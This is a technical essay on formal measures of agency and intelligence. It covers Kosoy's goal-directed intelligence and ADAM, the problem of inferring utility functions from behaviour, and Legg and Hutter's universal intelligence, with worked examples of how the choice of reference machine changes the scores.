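If ζ has a short description, even a perfect chess player can have only a small overall score, because a short program can find its moves by search. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but K measures only a program's length, not its running time.

### Kosoy's earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy had run into this problem before the work with Appel, while trying to define when behaviour alone is enough to show that a policy has a goal. Every policy is optimal for some prior and some utility function, so being optimal in this sense does not show that a policy has a goal. The utility function can reward only following the policy, or the prior can be chosen so that any departure from the policy leads to disaster.

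Requiring the policy to be much more complex than the prior and the utility function would fix this, but only with a complexity measure other than K. As the brute-force description shows, an optimal policy with a computable prior can't meet the requirement under K. Kosoy therefore replaces K with a measure C that counts computation as well as description length. Searching through all strings of n bits adds roughly as much to C as writing down n bits.

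A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over environments, built from C. The inequality means that the complexity of the simplest program that does as well as π exceeds the combined complexity of the goal and the prior by at least g. Suppose the simplest program that plays chess as well as some candidate has a complexity of 500 bits. If the goal of winning at chess, including the rules, has a complexity of 120 bits and the prior has a complexity of 10, the candidate has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 370.

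C(U) penalizes elaborate goals. A utility function that rewards only following π must contain a description of π, so C(U) is about as large as the complexity of π and nothing is left over for g.

The term D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adapted to environments, and it penalizes unusual priors. It is large if ζ gives very little weight to possibilities that have substantial weight under ζ₀. Kosoy includes it partly to exclude dogmatic priors. If ζ is a mixture that gives ζ₀ a weight of 1/8, for example, the penalty is at most 3 bits.

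This penalty seems weaker than Kosoy intends, though. Consider a prior with half its weight on ζ₀ and half on an environment where any departure from π leads to disaster. The penalty is at most 1 bit, even if π is an enormous table of arbitrary answers. Under this prior, a simple policy may do worse than π because it can't reproduce enough of the table to avoid the disaster. The arbitrary table would then count as highly goal-directed. Kosoy says that encoding the policy in the prior gains nothing, but that would require a penalty for the length of the prior's description, and the divergence measures only how far the prior has moved from ζ₀.

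If U and ζ are fixed, both penalties are fixed too, and g depends only on the smallest C among the policies that do as well as π. Kosoy remarks that this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^(−C) as the weight of each. The two differ slightly because Yudkowsky adds up the weights of all the policies that do as well, whereas Kosoy uses only the one with the smallest C. For example, if one such policy has a C of 20 bits and two others have 21 bits each, their weights add up to 2^(−19), so Yudkowsky's measure gives 19 bits, while the smallest C is 20.

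### The 2023 version

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a successor called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. ADAM uses K again and handles brute-force search differently. Each reference machine M has its own simplicity prior ζ_M, which covers all computable environments but is not computable. A program therefore can't compute the expected utilities it would need to search for the best policy under ζ_M, so the brute-force bound no longer applies.

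Each pair of a utility function U and a machine M has a value, which is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus K(U, M), the length of the shortest joint description of the pair. ADAM is the highest of these values, or the limit they approach if none is highest. Hiding π inside the prior now means hiding it inside M, which makes M's description longer. This appears to close the gap in the earlier definition.

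For a computable policy, ADAM is at most the policy's complexity plus a constant. Kosoy interprets ADAM as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A long table of arbitrary answers takes many bits to describe, but few of them should contribute to its agency.

Kosoy lists two variants that use random policies. One only replaces the complexity of the simplest equally good policy with g under a simplicity baseline. This is again the maximum of g − K(U), except that the prior has to be inferred along with the goal. The other averages 2^g over all pairs of goal and prior, with more weight on simpler pairs, then takes the logarithm. In the room, with the three goals and the invented lengths, the averaging version gives the follower 4.03 bits, almost the same as the 4 bits from Comfort alone. The faulty follower's score rises from −1.8 to −0.7 because no single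 goal accounts for most of its total.

Up to a constant, the version that uses the best pair and random policies never gives a higher score than the other two. Whether all three agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the simplest policy, because she can show that it gives some very complex policies a score close to their full complexity. She doesn't know whether the other two do the same.

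### Why no program scores infinity

ADAM can be infinite. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a simplicity prior over all computable environments. No program can compute AIXI's actions, and no computable policy achieves as much expected reward under that prior, so there is no simplest equally good policy whose bits can be counted.

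In Kosoy and Appel's physicalist version, the candidate must be a program, because the definition refers to its source code and to what happens when the world runs it. AIXI has no finite source code, so it gets no score. Any program G implements a policy whose complexity is at most the length of G plus a constant. By the bound derived above, a program of 1,000 bits can therefore score at most 1,000 bits plus a constant under a simplicity baseline. A uniform baseline over finitely many policies also keeps g finite, with a maximum of 10 bits in the original room. An infinite score would require a baseline that gives zero probability to the candidate's policy and to every policy that does at least as well.

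Kosoy and Appel consider recovering an ideal agent by allowing candidates that aren't ordinary programs, but they find a circularity. The best policy can depend on the agent's code, since the utility function may refer to that code. The histories on which the agent is held responsible for its actions can also depend on the code. Rewriting the code to carry out the best policy may therefore change which policy is best. They see no obvious reason why repeated rewriting should ever settle on an agent that is optimal by its own standards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that an ideal agent is at least a less natural idea in this framework, and that we may have to be content with a measure of agency.

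Kosoy and Appel expect that finite scores can still be arbitrarily high. A program can obtain a copy of its own source code by a standard trick called quining. It could then search by brute force for a policy whose expected utility is within some small margin of the best possible, and follow that policy. Shrinking the margin should raise g above any given number, but proving this will require a version of the theory without a fixed time limit.

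## How much does the score depend on the utility function credited to the program?

Any behaviour, not just those in the room, is optimal for its own Copy function. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a precise version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They couple a policy to an environment that can send a success signal, and call the policy optimal if it maximizes the probability of at least one success. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some such environment, because one can choose an environment where the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that randomizes is never the only optimal one, because when it is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes are optimal too.

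The rule that maximizes g − K(U) is supposed to prevent these made-to-measure goals from winning. Whether it does depends on the baseline.

### Overfitting under a uniform baseline

Suppose a candidate chooses from a set A of actions at every step. A uniformly random policy matches each of the candidate's actions with probability 1/|A|, so each step adds log₂|A| bits to g on the candidate's Copy function. The function's description can stay the same length, because it can contain the candidate's program and an instruction to reward whatever that program would do. After n steps the net score is about n log₂|A| − K(G∗), which grows without limit as n increases.

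A commenter raised this problem in a discussion of PreDCA, Kosoy's protocol for learning a user's values. Once a person has taken more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the rule would credit them with the goal of acting exactly as that brain would. For example, if specifying the brain took a trillion bits and each step offered eight actions, the Copy function would offset those trillion bits after about 333 billion steps and gain 3 bits with each further step.

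Another participant replied that the argument doesn't need such a threshold, because each further action adds one symbol to the description of U and divides the probability by |A|. On this account, the Copy function gains whenever there are more than two actions. But specifying an arbitrary choice among eight actions takes three bits, which cancels the three bits gained. A long string of coin flips therefore gains nothing from its own Copy function, since gains come only from actions that a shorter program already determines.

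To show how this affects the inferred goal, we extend the room example to 1,000 signals and have the thermostat answer every fifth one wrongly. It matches 800, and a random policy does at least that well with a probability of about 2^(−283). On Comfort, which we give an invented length of 6 bits, the thermostat's net score is 277. Its Copy function rewards a mismatch on every fifth signal and a match on all the others. If describing that function takes 20 bits, the thermostat's net score on it is 980. Under the rule, we would therefore infer with overwhelming confidence that the thermostat's goal includes answering every fifth signal wrongly.

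A candidate that followed Comfort flawlessly would not have this problem, because Comfort and Copy would both give it 1,000 bits and Comfort has the shorter description. Overfitting affects candidates that pursue a simple goal imperfectly, surely including people.

### A simplicity baseline and the wrapper objection

Under a simplicity baseline, g can't exceed the length of the candidate's policy by more than a constant. The Copy function contains that policy, so K(U) is about as large as g, and the net score stays near zero however long the candidate runs. If the faulty thermostat's policy takes 18 bits to describe, then for its Copy function g is about 18 bits and K(U) is 20, whether there are a thousand signals or a million.

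This prevents the runaway, but it doesn't guarantee that the intended goal scores highest. "Repeat the signal" is a simpler policy than the thermostat's and does better on Comfort. If that policy takes 5 bits to describe, the thermostat scores at most about 5 bits on Comfort, from which 6 are subtracted. Both explanations score slightly below zero, and the difference between them is too small to mean much.

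Kosoy defended the same idea against a commenter on her earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence. The commenter pointed out that a Copy function is a thin wrapper around a policy, so it seemed any policy could count as maximizing a reward with almost no added penalty. Kosoy replied that the penalty is very large by her standard, since a high score requires the reward function to be much simpler than the policy.

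The commenter then argued that this could never happen, because one could use the wrapper to turn any short reward function back into an equally short policy. Kosoy answered that this holds only for the contrived reward function. One can recover a policy from the wrapper by unwrapping it, but getting a good chess policy from the rules of chess requires searching through positions. The goal of winning could therefore earn the chess player in the earlier example hundreds of bits, whereas a reward for copying its moves would earn roughly none.

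The answer depends on her measure C, which counts that search. With plain Kolmogorov complexity instead and a computable prior, the commenter would be nearly right about the chess player too.

Kosoy has also suggested restricting the reward functions to "instrumental" ones, which depend on the state of the environment rather than on arbitrary features of the agent's own behaviour. A preference for a warm room could qualify, unlike a preference for answering 0100100111 for its own sake.

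### Preferences and biases

People are not perfect optimizers, so inferring what they want also means deciding which of their actions are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity is not enough to decide which actions are mistakes.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person if p(R) equals the person's actual policy. They assume the observer already knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help.

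Without further assumptions, any reward function R is possible, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's policy anyway. An AI that has to act despite this uncertainty can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Three degenerate pairs are very simple:

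- The *indifferent* pair has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that always outputs the person's policy π.
- The *greedy* pair has a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The *anti-greedy* pair has the negative of the greedy pair's reward and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

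The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whose planner gives π when applied to its reward function. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more operations, such as a minus sign or a loop that finds the largest value. In any programming language that expresses these operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, if (p, R) is compatible, then so is a pair with the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of the reward before applying p. A person who wants R therefore has almost as short a description as someone who wants the opposite but reverses that goal when planning.

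Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair, the one we would endorse, is much longer than the degenerate pairs. Their main argument is that the intended pair must contain a lot of detail. For example, it must specify how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay, and why this "anchoring" effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, even within one culture, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

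A critic objected that containing more information doesn't make something more complex. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by applying the right planner to the right reward function. A search for short programs would then find this intended pair first, and each degenerate pair would contain it. The critic compared this to physics, where a list of all events is a degenerate "law" but the real laws are the shortest way to generate the list.

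Armstrong replied that a pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall is trivial for the degenerate pairs (zero everywhere, or the same value at every step) but complicated for the intended pair. A program that produces both the policy and the shortfall should be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless there is a simple way to calculate the shortfall from the policy, which nobody has found so far.

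The critic seems right that the conjecture is open, but would gain little even if the intended pair were the shortest. The proof would still put the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair within a few bits of it. If the intended pair were five bits shorter than a rival, it would be 32 times as probable, but a different reference machine could remove that advantage.

### The degenerate pairs under g − K(U)

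Kosoy's rule compares the candidate with random policies and doesn't include a planner, so we can test it with the reward function from each pair. The table uses the original ten-signal room and a uniform baseline. The lengths are again invented, with 2 bits for a utility function that is always 0 and 1 bit for a minus sign.

| Pair | Utility function | Follower | Faulty follower |
|---|---|---|---|
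| Intended | Comfort | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| Indifferent | Always 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Greedy | Its own Copy function | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Anti-greedy | Minus its own Copy function | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Reversed | Minus Comfort | −7.0 | −7.0 |

The indifferent utility function gives g = 0 under any baseline, because every policy does at least as well as the candidate. The anti-greedy function also gives g = 0, because the candidate gets the worst possible result, and the function's long description makes the net score very low. The greedy function is the Copy function again, and its net score is about zero under a simplicity baseline.

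The reversed function, −U, fails for a more general reason. If the candidate scores g bits on U, at most a fraction 2^(−g) of random policies do better than it on U. All the others do at least as well as it on −U, so its score on −U is at most −log₂(1 − 2^(−g)). For a candidate with 10 bits on U, this is 0.0014 bits. As before, the bound assumes ordinary expected utility. By contrast, the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can credit a candidate with a goal that it reliably fails to achieve.

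In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says she disagrees with Mindermann and Armstrong about whether one can infer a utility function from behaviour. The calculation supports her on the degenerate pairs, but it doesn't contradict their theorem. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which observation alone can't provide. Kosoy's rule relies on the assumption that an agent is hard to beat at getting what it wants, which is a normative assumption in this sense.

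This assumption is sometimes false. Some people with insomnia try so hard to fall asleep that they keep themselves awake. If the rule were applied only to nights when this happens, it would favour the goal of staying awake.

Milder biases are ambiguous too. Suppose someone shops sensibly except for anchoring, which takes k bits to describe. We could treat the anchoring as a mistake and leave it out of U, or add it to U as a preference for paying more after seeing a large number. Adding it makes U about k bits longer. Under a simplicity baseline, it can raise g by about k bits at most, because a policy needs only about k more bits to include the anchoring, so the two readings score about the same. Under a uniform baseline, the anchoring would eventually count as a preference, like the thermostat's errors.

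Including an odd habit in the utility function can raise the score overall if pursuing the habit takes more ingenuity than describing it. Wanting a cigarette is easy to describe, but getting one at midnight in a strange town may take elaborate planning. If the complexity measure counts that planning, the rule will treat smoking as something the person wants, even if they say they would rather quit.

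### Different goals, same behaviour

Two utility functions can also differ only in situations that the agent never brings about. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gave the example of an AI that plays Go. If its utility for some bizarre board position changed from −1 to −1.01, the winning strategy would presumably stay the same.

The same behavior can also fit different combinations of beliefs and utilities. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet. A 50% chance of losing 2 units of utility has the same weight in the decision as a 10% chance of losing 10. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests that if we have to infer the prior along with the utility function, we should try to recover only their product.

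McGregor and colleagues find even more freedom in what can be attributed to a policy. In their framework, one environment represents both the agent's goal and its supposed beliefs. Many environments can make the same policy uniquely optimal, and these can have very little in common. The standard theorems of decision theory leave much less freedom because they start from an agent's preferences, which determine its utilities up to simple changes of scale. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone and say that their framework cannot yet decide which attribution is better. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power. Kosoy's rule does rank goals, but those with equal values of g − K(U) tie.

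Kosoy conjectured that the remaining ambiguity would not matter for sufficiently intelligent agents, because confusing two goals that both fit the agent's policy would do little harm. Under the conjecture, there is a threshold of goal-directed intelligence for any utility function U, prior and small tolerance. If a policy reaches this threshold for U and its prior, and also for another utility function and prior, then behaving optimally for the second pair loses no more of U than the tolerance.

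A commenter objected that this would still not identify U, since different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she wanted to produce behaviour that optimizes the unknown U, perhaps with more computing power than the original agent had, rather than to identify U. She added that the formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a narrower conjecture, which covers only ideal agents of the AIXI type and holds the prior fixed. Under this conjecture, if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, then near any given course of events the functions differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. After the Go example, Kosoy agreed that this was also false. One can copy a utility function but set it to 0 after some action the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason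 to take that action, so its policy remains ideal, although the two functions may assign completely different values to what happens afterwards.

Kosoy points out that even a corrected conjecture would leave a practical difficulty. The inference presumably becomes exact only as the agency score goes to infinity, but an agent with an infinite score is already optimal, so an AI that copied its goal could not do better. At any finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She hopes to get around this by modelling an imitator with an advantage over the original, such as faster hardware.

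### Would a cruder version of human values win?

The penalty on K(U) breaks ties in favour of the simpler goal. Another commenter on PreDCA argued that this could be exactly wrong for people. Let U₁ be human happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, and let U₂ be what people would value if they were much smarter, which might rule out keeping everyone's brain happy in a vat. U₂ is probably harder to describe. If an ordinary person's behaviour does about equally well on both, the penalty will make U₁ more probable, by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ if its description is 100 bits shorter and the values of g are equal.

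People probably do not do equally well on U₁ and U₂, since they often turn down easy ways to change their brain chemistry. If a simple policy of taking drugs whenever possible produced more of the relevant chemical states than an ordinary life does, g for U₁ could be no higher than roughly the length of that policy. g for U₂ could be much higher if no comparably simple policy did as well on U₂ as the person does.

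Beyond its actual history, the candidate's policy also includes what the person would do after learning new facts, if the prior gives those situations some probability. Kosoy remarks in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people usually recognize irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it makes them act differently. A policy that includes such changes contains some evidence about what the person would want on reflection.

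The objection is strongest for choices that only a very powerful AI would make possible, such as the brains in vats. People have few opportunities to act on their views about such choices, so two utility functions can easily agree on everything a person is likely to do while disagreeing about the vats. For U₂ to overcome a 100-bit disadvantage in length, the person's policy would have to be more than 100 bits harder to beat on U₂ than on U₁.

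## What does universal intelligence measure, and how much depends on the choice of environments?

Nobody can calculate the random-policy score without first supplying or inferring a utility function. Universal intelligence skips this step, because each environment comes with its own rewards. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. Such an environment may involve chance. No short program can predict a long series of coin tosses, but a very short one can state that each side has a probability of one half.

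V(π, μ) is the total reward that π is expected to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game could meet this condition by paying 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, V is then 1/2 for always guessing 1, 1/3 for guessing at random and 1/4 for always guessing 2. The usual alternative is to discount rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for each step of delay. An agent with that discount hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and for any such limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single measure rather than a different one for each discount.

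The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Some weighting is needed because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

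*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that shorter programs are better as answers, but the environments here are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Legg and Hutter, however, distinguish complexity from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it always gives the maximum reward.

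They also roughly rank a few agents. A random agent comes near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better. It still fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because it doesn't remember its own actions. Adding the last two rounds to the table solves this, and planning one step ahead raises the score again. Deep Blue ranks below the simplest table-based agent because it can only play chess.

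Υ is a policy's expected reward when an environment is drawn at random, with these weights as probabilities, and the policy isn't told which one. (If the weights add up to less than 1, there is a chance that no environment is drawn and the reward is 0.) AIXI is by definition the policy that maximizes this expected reward, so it has the highest score. At each step, it considers only the environments that fit the history so far, in proportion to their probability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which presents the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, calls the incomputability of both AIXI and the measure "the big crux".

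### A process without a reward signal

Universal intelligence suits an agent that someone has built to seek rewards, but a process inside a world program has no input labelled "reward". Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. They say that reward in people is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. In their view, a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they include this system in the environment for simplicity.

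This works badly for a process with a goal of its own. Suppose a chess player plays to win whether or not winning pays. For every environment that pays her for winning, there is another that pays her for losing, and she plays the same way in both. More generally, if V is an average reward between 0 and 1, we can replace each reward r by 1 − r, so that an environment in which she earned 0.9 becomes one in which she earns 0.1.

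If both members of each such pair have the same weight, and the weights sum to 1, her score is 1/2. A random agent gets the same score, and so does any other process that ignores the reward signal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider such a symmetric prior a natural choice. If the weights within pairs are unequal, the chess player could score more or less than 1/2, but only because her goal happens to agree or conflict with the rewards in the heavily weighted environments.

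One could replace the rewards with a utility function. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* argues that the reward signal is not essential to the theory and that a broad class of utility functions would work too. But then someone has to find the right utility function for the process, and universal intelligence was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose only two environments matter. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8.

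| Complexities of the two environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 bits and 1 bit | 0.325 | 0.525 |

A leads only if the first environment has more than 1.5 times the weight of the second, so a one-bit difference in their description lengths, in either direction, decides which agent scores higher. An agent that could quickly tell the environments apart, and then earn 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second, would beat both A and B in either case, scoring 0.65 or 0.625.

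A change of reference machine can swap complexities like these. The invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with Lisp and Python, limits the change in any complexity to a fixed number of bits, c. But changing an environment's complexity by c bits changes its weight by a factor of 2^c. If c is 10, one environment's weight can rise by a factor of 1,024 while another's falls by the same factor, which changes their ratio by a factor of about a million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the same effect in trained predictors. A guarantee on their average error keeps its form under a new machine, but its constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the compiler overhead.

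Legg and Hutter concede that switching from one machine to another can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, and they find that choosing among natural machines has little effect on the order of their simple examples.

Hibbard shows that without such a restriction, a single environment can dominate the score. He constructs a machine on which the single digit 1 is a complete program for any one environment we choose, while the programs for all other environments must begin with n + 1 zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the others together get at most 2^(−n−1). If n is 20, the environment is chess, and Deep Blue earns 0.9 at it, Deep Blue would score about 0.45. A versatile learner that earns 0.1 at chess would score only about 0.05, no matter how well it does elsewhere.

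### What a bad machine does to AIXI

Leike and Hutter investigate how bad the choice of machine can be. They scale rewards so that V and Υ lie between 0 and 1. A universal machine gives a weighted mixture of all the environments in their class. Their basic tool is a lemma that the mixture remains universal if we increase the weight of any one environment and shrink the other weights in proportion.

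The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that only cares about its first m steps. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter define a machine that uses the first m bits of each program as a mask, and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and because the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

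The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the original mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the original mixture keeps a weight of about 1%, AIXI can expect a total reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows π as long as it expects more than that from π. Both parts of the prior make identical predictions while AIXI follows π, so it never sees evidence that deviating would go unpunished.

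For example, suppose AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, and π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. This prior wouldn't make an agent that cares only about its next reward follow π, because a later punishment doesn't matter to it.

These priors allow very large changes in the scores:

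- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when someone measures it with another. The proof uses the fact that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score by copying its first actions from a table, since sufficiently distant rewards hardly count.
- We can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure. Suppose 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment that pays 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
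- For any computable policy, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On a suitable machine, doing nothing is almost perfectly intelligent.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion requires no weights on the environments, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it, including AIXI, so it can't distinguish between them.

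Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to contain one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than π there, so it can't Pareto dominate π.

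It follows that no ranking of two policies holds for every machine, unless they tie in every environment. Leike and Hutter do not state this corollary, but if each policy beats the other in some environment, we can use their lemma to give either environment nearly all the weight. A common way to avoid depending on the choice of machine is to prove only results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice among theorists in this field, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows it after admitting that its universal prior merely replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. Under this restriction, we could never prove that one policy has higher universal intelligence than another.

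Leike and Hutter mention one standard that avoids the choice of machine. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, on average over time, its expected future reward approaches the best available from the agent's current position. AIXI modified to explore more achieves this in every computable environment. However, an agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters, since no better reward is available from there. The standard also requires an agent to explore even when it knows that the result is likely to be disastrous.

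### Equal weights and no free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight would avoid the choice of machine, but every agent can then get the same score. Hibbard considers finite environments, partly because the physical universe seems to contain at most about 10⁹⁰ bits. Each environment has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. He requires that an environment never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards.

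To prove this, Hibbard pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, which can happen only once. Each possible reward is therefore equally likely at every step. If rewards are 0 or 1, the agent's expected reward for its first action is 1/2, whatever it does. The first reward gives no information about the second, so the expected reward is 1/2 again. If states could repeat, an agent could remember which action had been rewarded and choose it the next time.

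Hibbard argues that our universe satisfies this condition, since the second law of thermodynamics prevents the whole universe from returning to an earlier state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

Kolmogorov complexity does this, but it also allows the machine that puts half the weight on chess. Hibbard therefore proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum leaves finitely many environments, so complex ones could count for more than simple ones. This seems sensible for a practical test, though it replaces the arbitrary machine with a language that people designed for their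 own problems. Hibbard says that our definition of intelligence depends on intuitions from using our minds in the physical world.

### Can a natural machine settle the matter?

The most direct reply to these results is to exclude strange machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols a machine may have. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by treating imitation as a random process, in which a machine is more likely to turn into another that it can imitate with a short program. He looked for long-run probabilities that would single out some machines as the most natural, but no such probabilities exist.

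Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some trusted machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. The requirement can also fail to exclude dogmatic priors. With a dogmatic prior whose threshold is 1/16, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the original one. For the original machine to imitate the dogmatic one, its program must describe the original machine, π and the threshold, but this program need not be long if π is "do nothing".

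Recent work has not found a natural machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives only a partial answer: a class of machines with desirable properties must not assign arbitrary weights to universal machines or universal mixtures. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their preferred languages by adding an interpreter. Agreement would make different researchers' scores comparable, but the agreed machine could still favour some agents over others.

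Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is a prompt, and its length in bits depends on how improbable its words are under the model. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" takes few bits to describe a list that starts with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. A minimal Turing machine has no built-in knowledge of geography, so its program would have to spell out the names. Hernández-Orallo adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and accepts a question only if no other description of similar length gives a different continuation.

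In a trial with twelve language models, the models tended to do worse on questions with a higher calculated difficulty (rank correlation −0.79). Their measured abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a general ranking of AI models. These results are good evidence that such a machine can be used to predict what language models find hard. But the models learned from much the same culture as the reference machine, so we can't infer from the trial whether the test would be fair to a very different process. The models also only had to continue sequences, so the trial didn't test how well they act in environments.

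### Training first, or using the world we know

Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who turned universal intelligence into a practical test, claim that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any machine if they can train on sample environments first. They expect the choice of machine to matter more for limited agents. The claim about powerful agents is plausible for those that explore enough, but AIXI with the dogmatic prior is a counterexample. It will follow π during training too, as long as π earns tolerable reward, so it won't discover that the punishment it expects for deviating from π is imaginary.

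Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions the reply that priors from different machines converge as data accumulate. This reply suits prediction better than action, because a passive observer sees the next bit whatever it predicts, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally learns the value of its own policy but not of the alternatives. In any case, training doesn't help with a thermostat or any other process that can't learn.

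One could also base the weights on what we know about our universe. Legg and Veness suggest that a moderately complex reference machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. In a related proposal, one starts with a very simple machine and updates its prior on a long period of observations that fit our best model of the world. Environments that contradict the model then lose almost all their weight.

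I think this is the best of the replies for scoring part of a known world, because the situations that matter are those a candidate could meet there. But the score is then no longer universal. A person would score well partly because evolution adapted people to this planet, and an equally flexible agent adapted to different physics might score badly.

### Do random-policy measures avoid the problem?

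Kosoy contrasts universal intelligence with her measure of goal-directed intelligence. She claims that a version of her measure that uses K changes only by an additive constant between machines. The idea is that the measure uses the goal and prior that give a candidate its highest score, rather than a prior that the machine imposes, and the machine mainly affects how many bits the various descriptions take.

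The argument is clearest for ADAM, her 2023 measure, which is the largest of many differences between two description lengths. If a new machine changes every length by at most c bits, each difference changes by at most 2c bits. The maximum then also changes by at most 2c bits if it is finite, and stays infinite if it is infinite.

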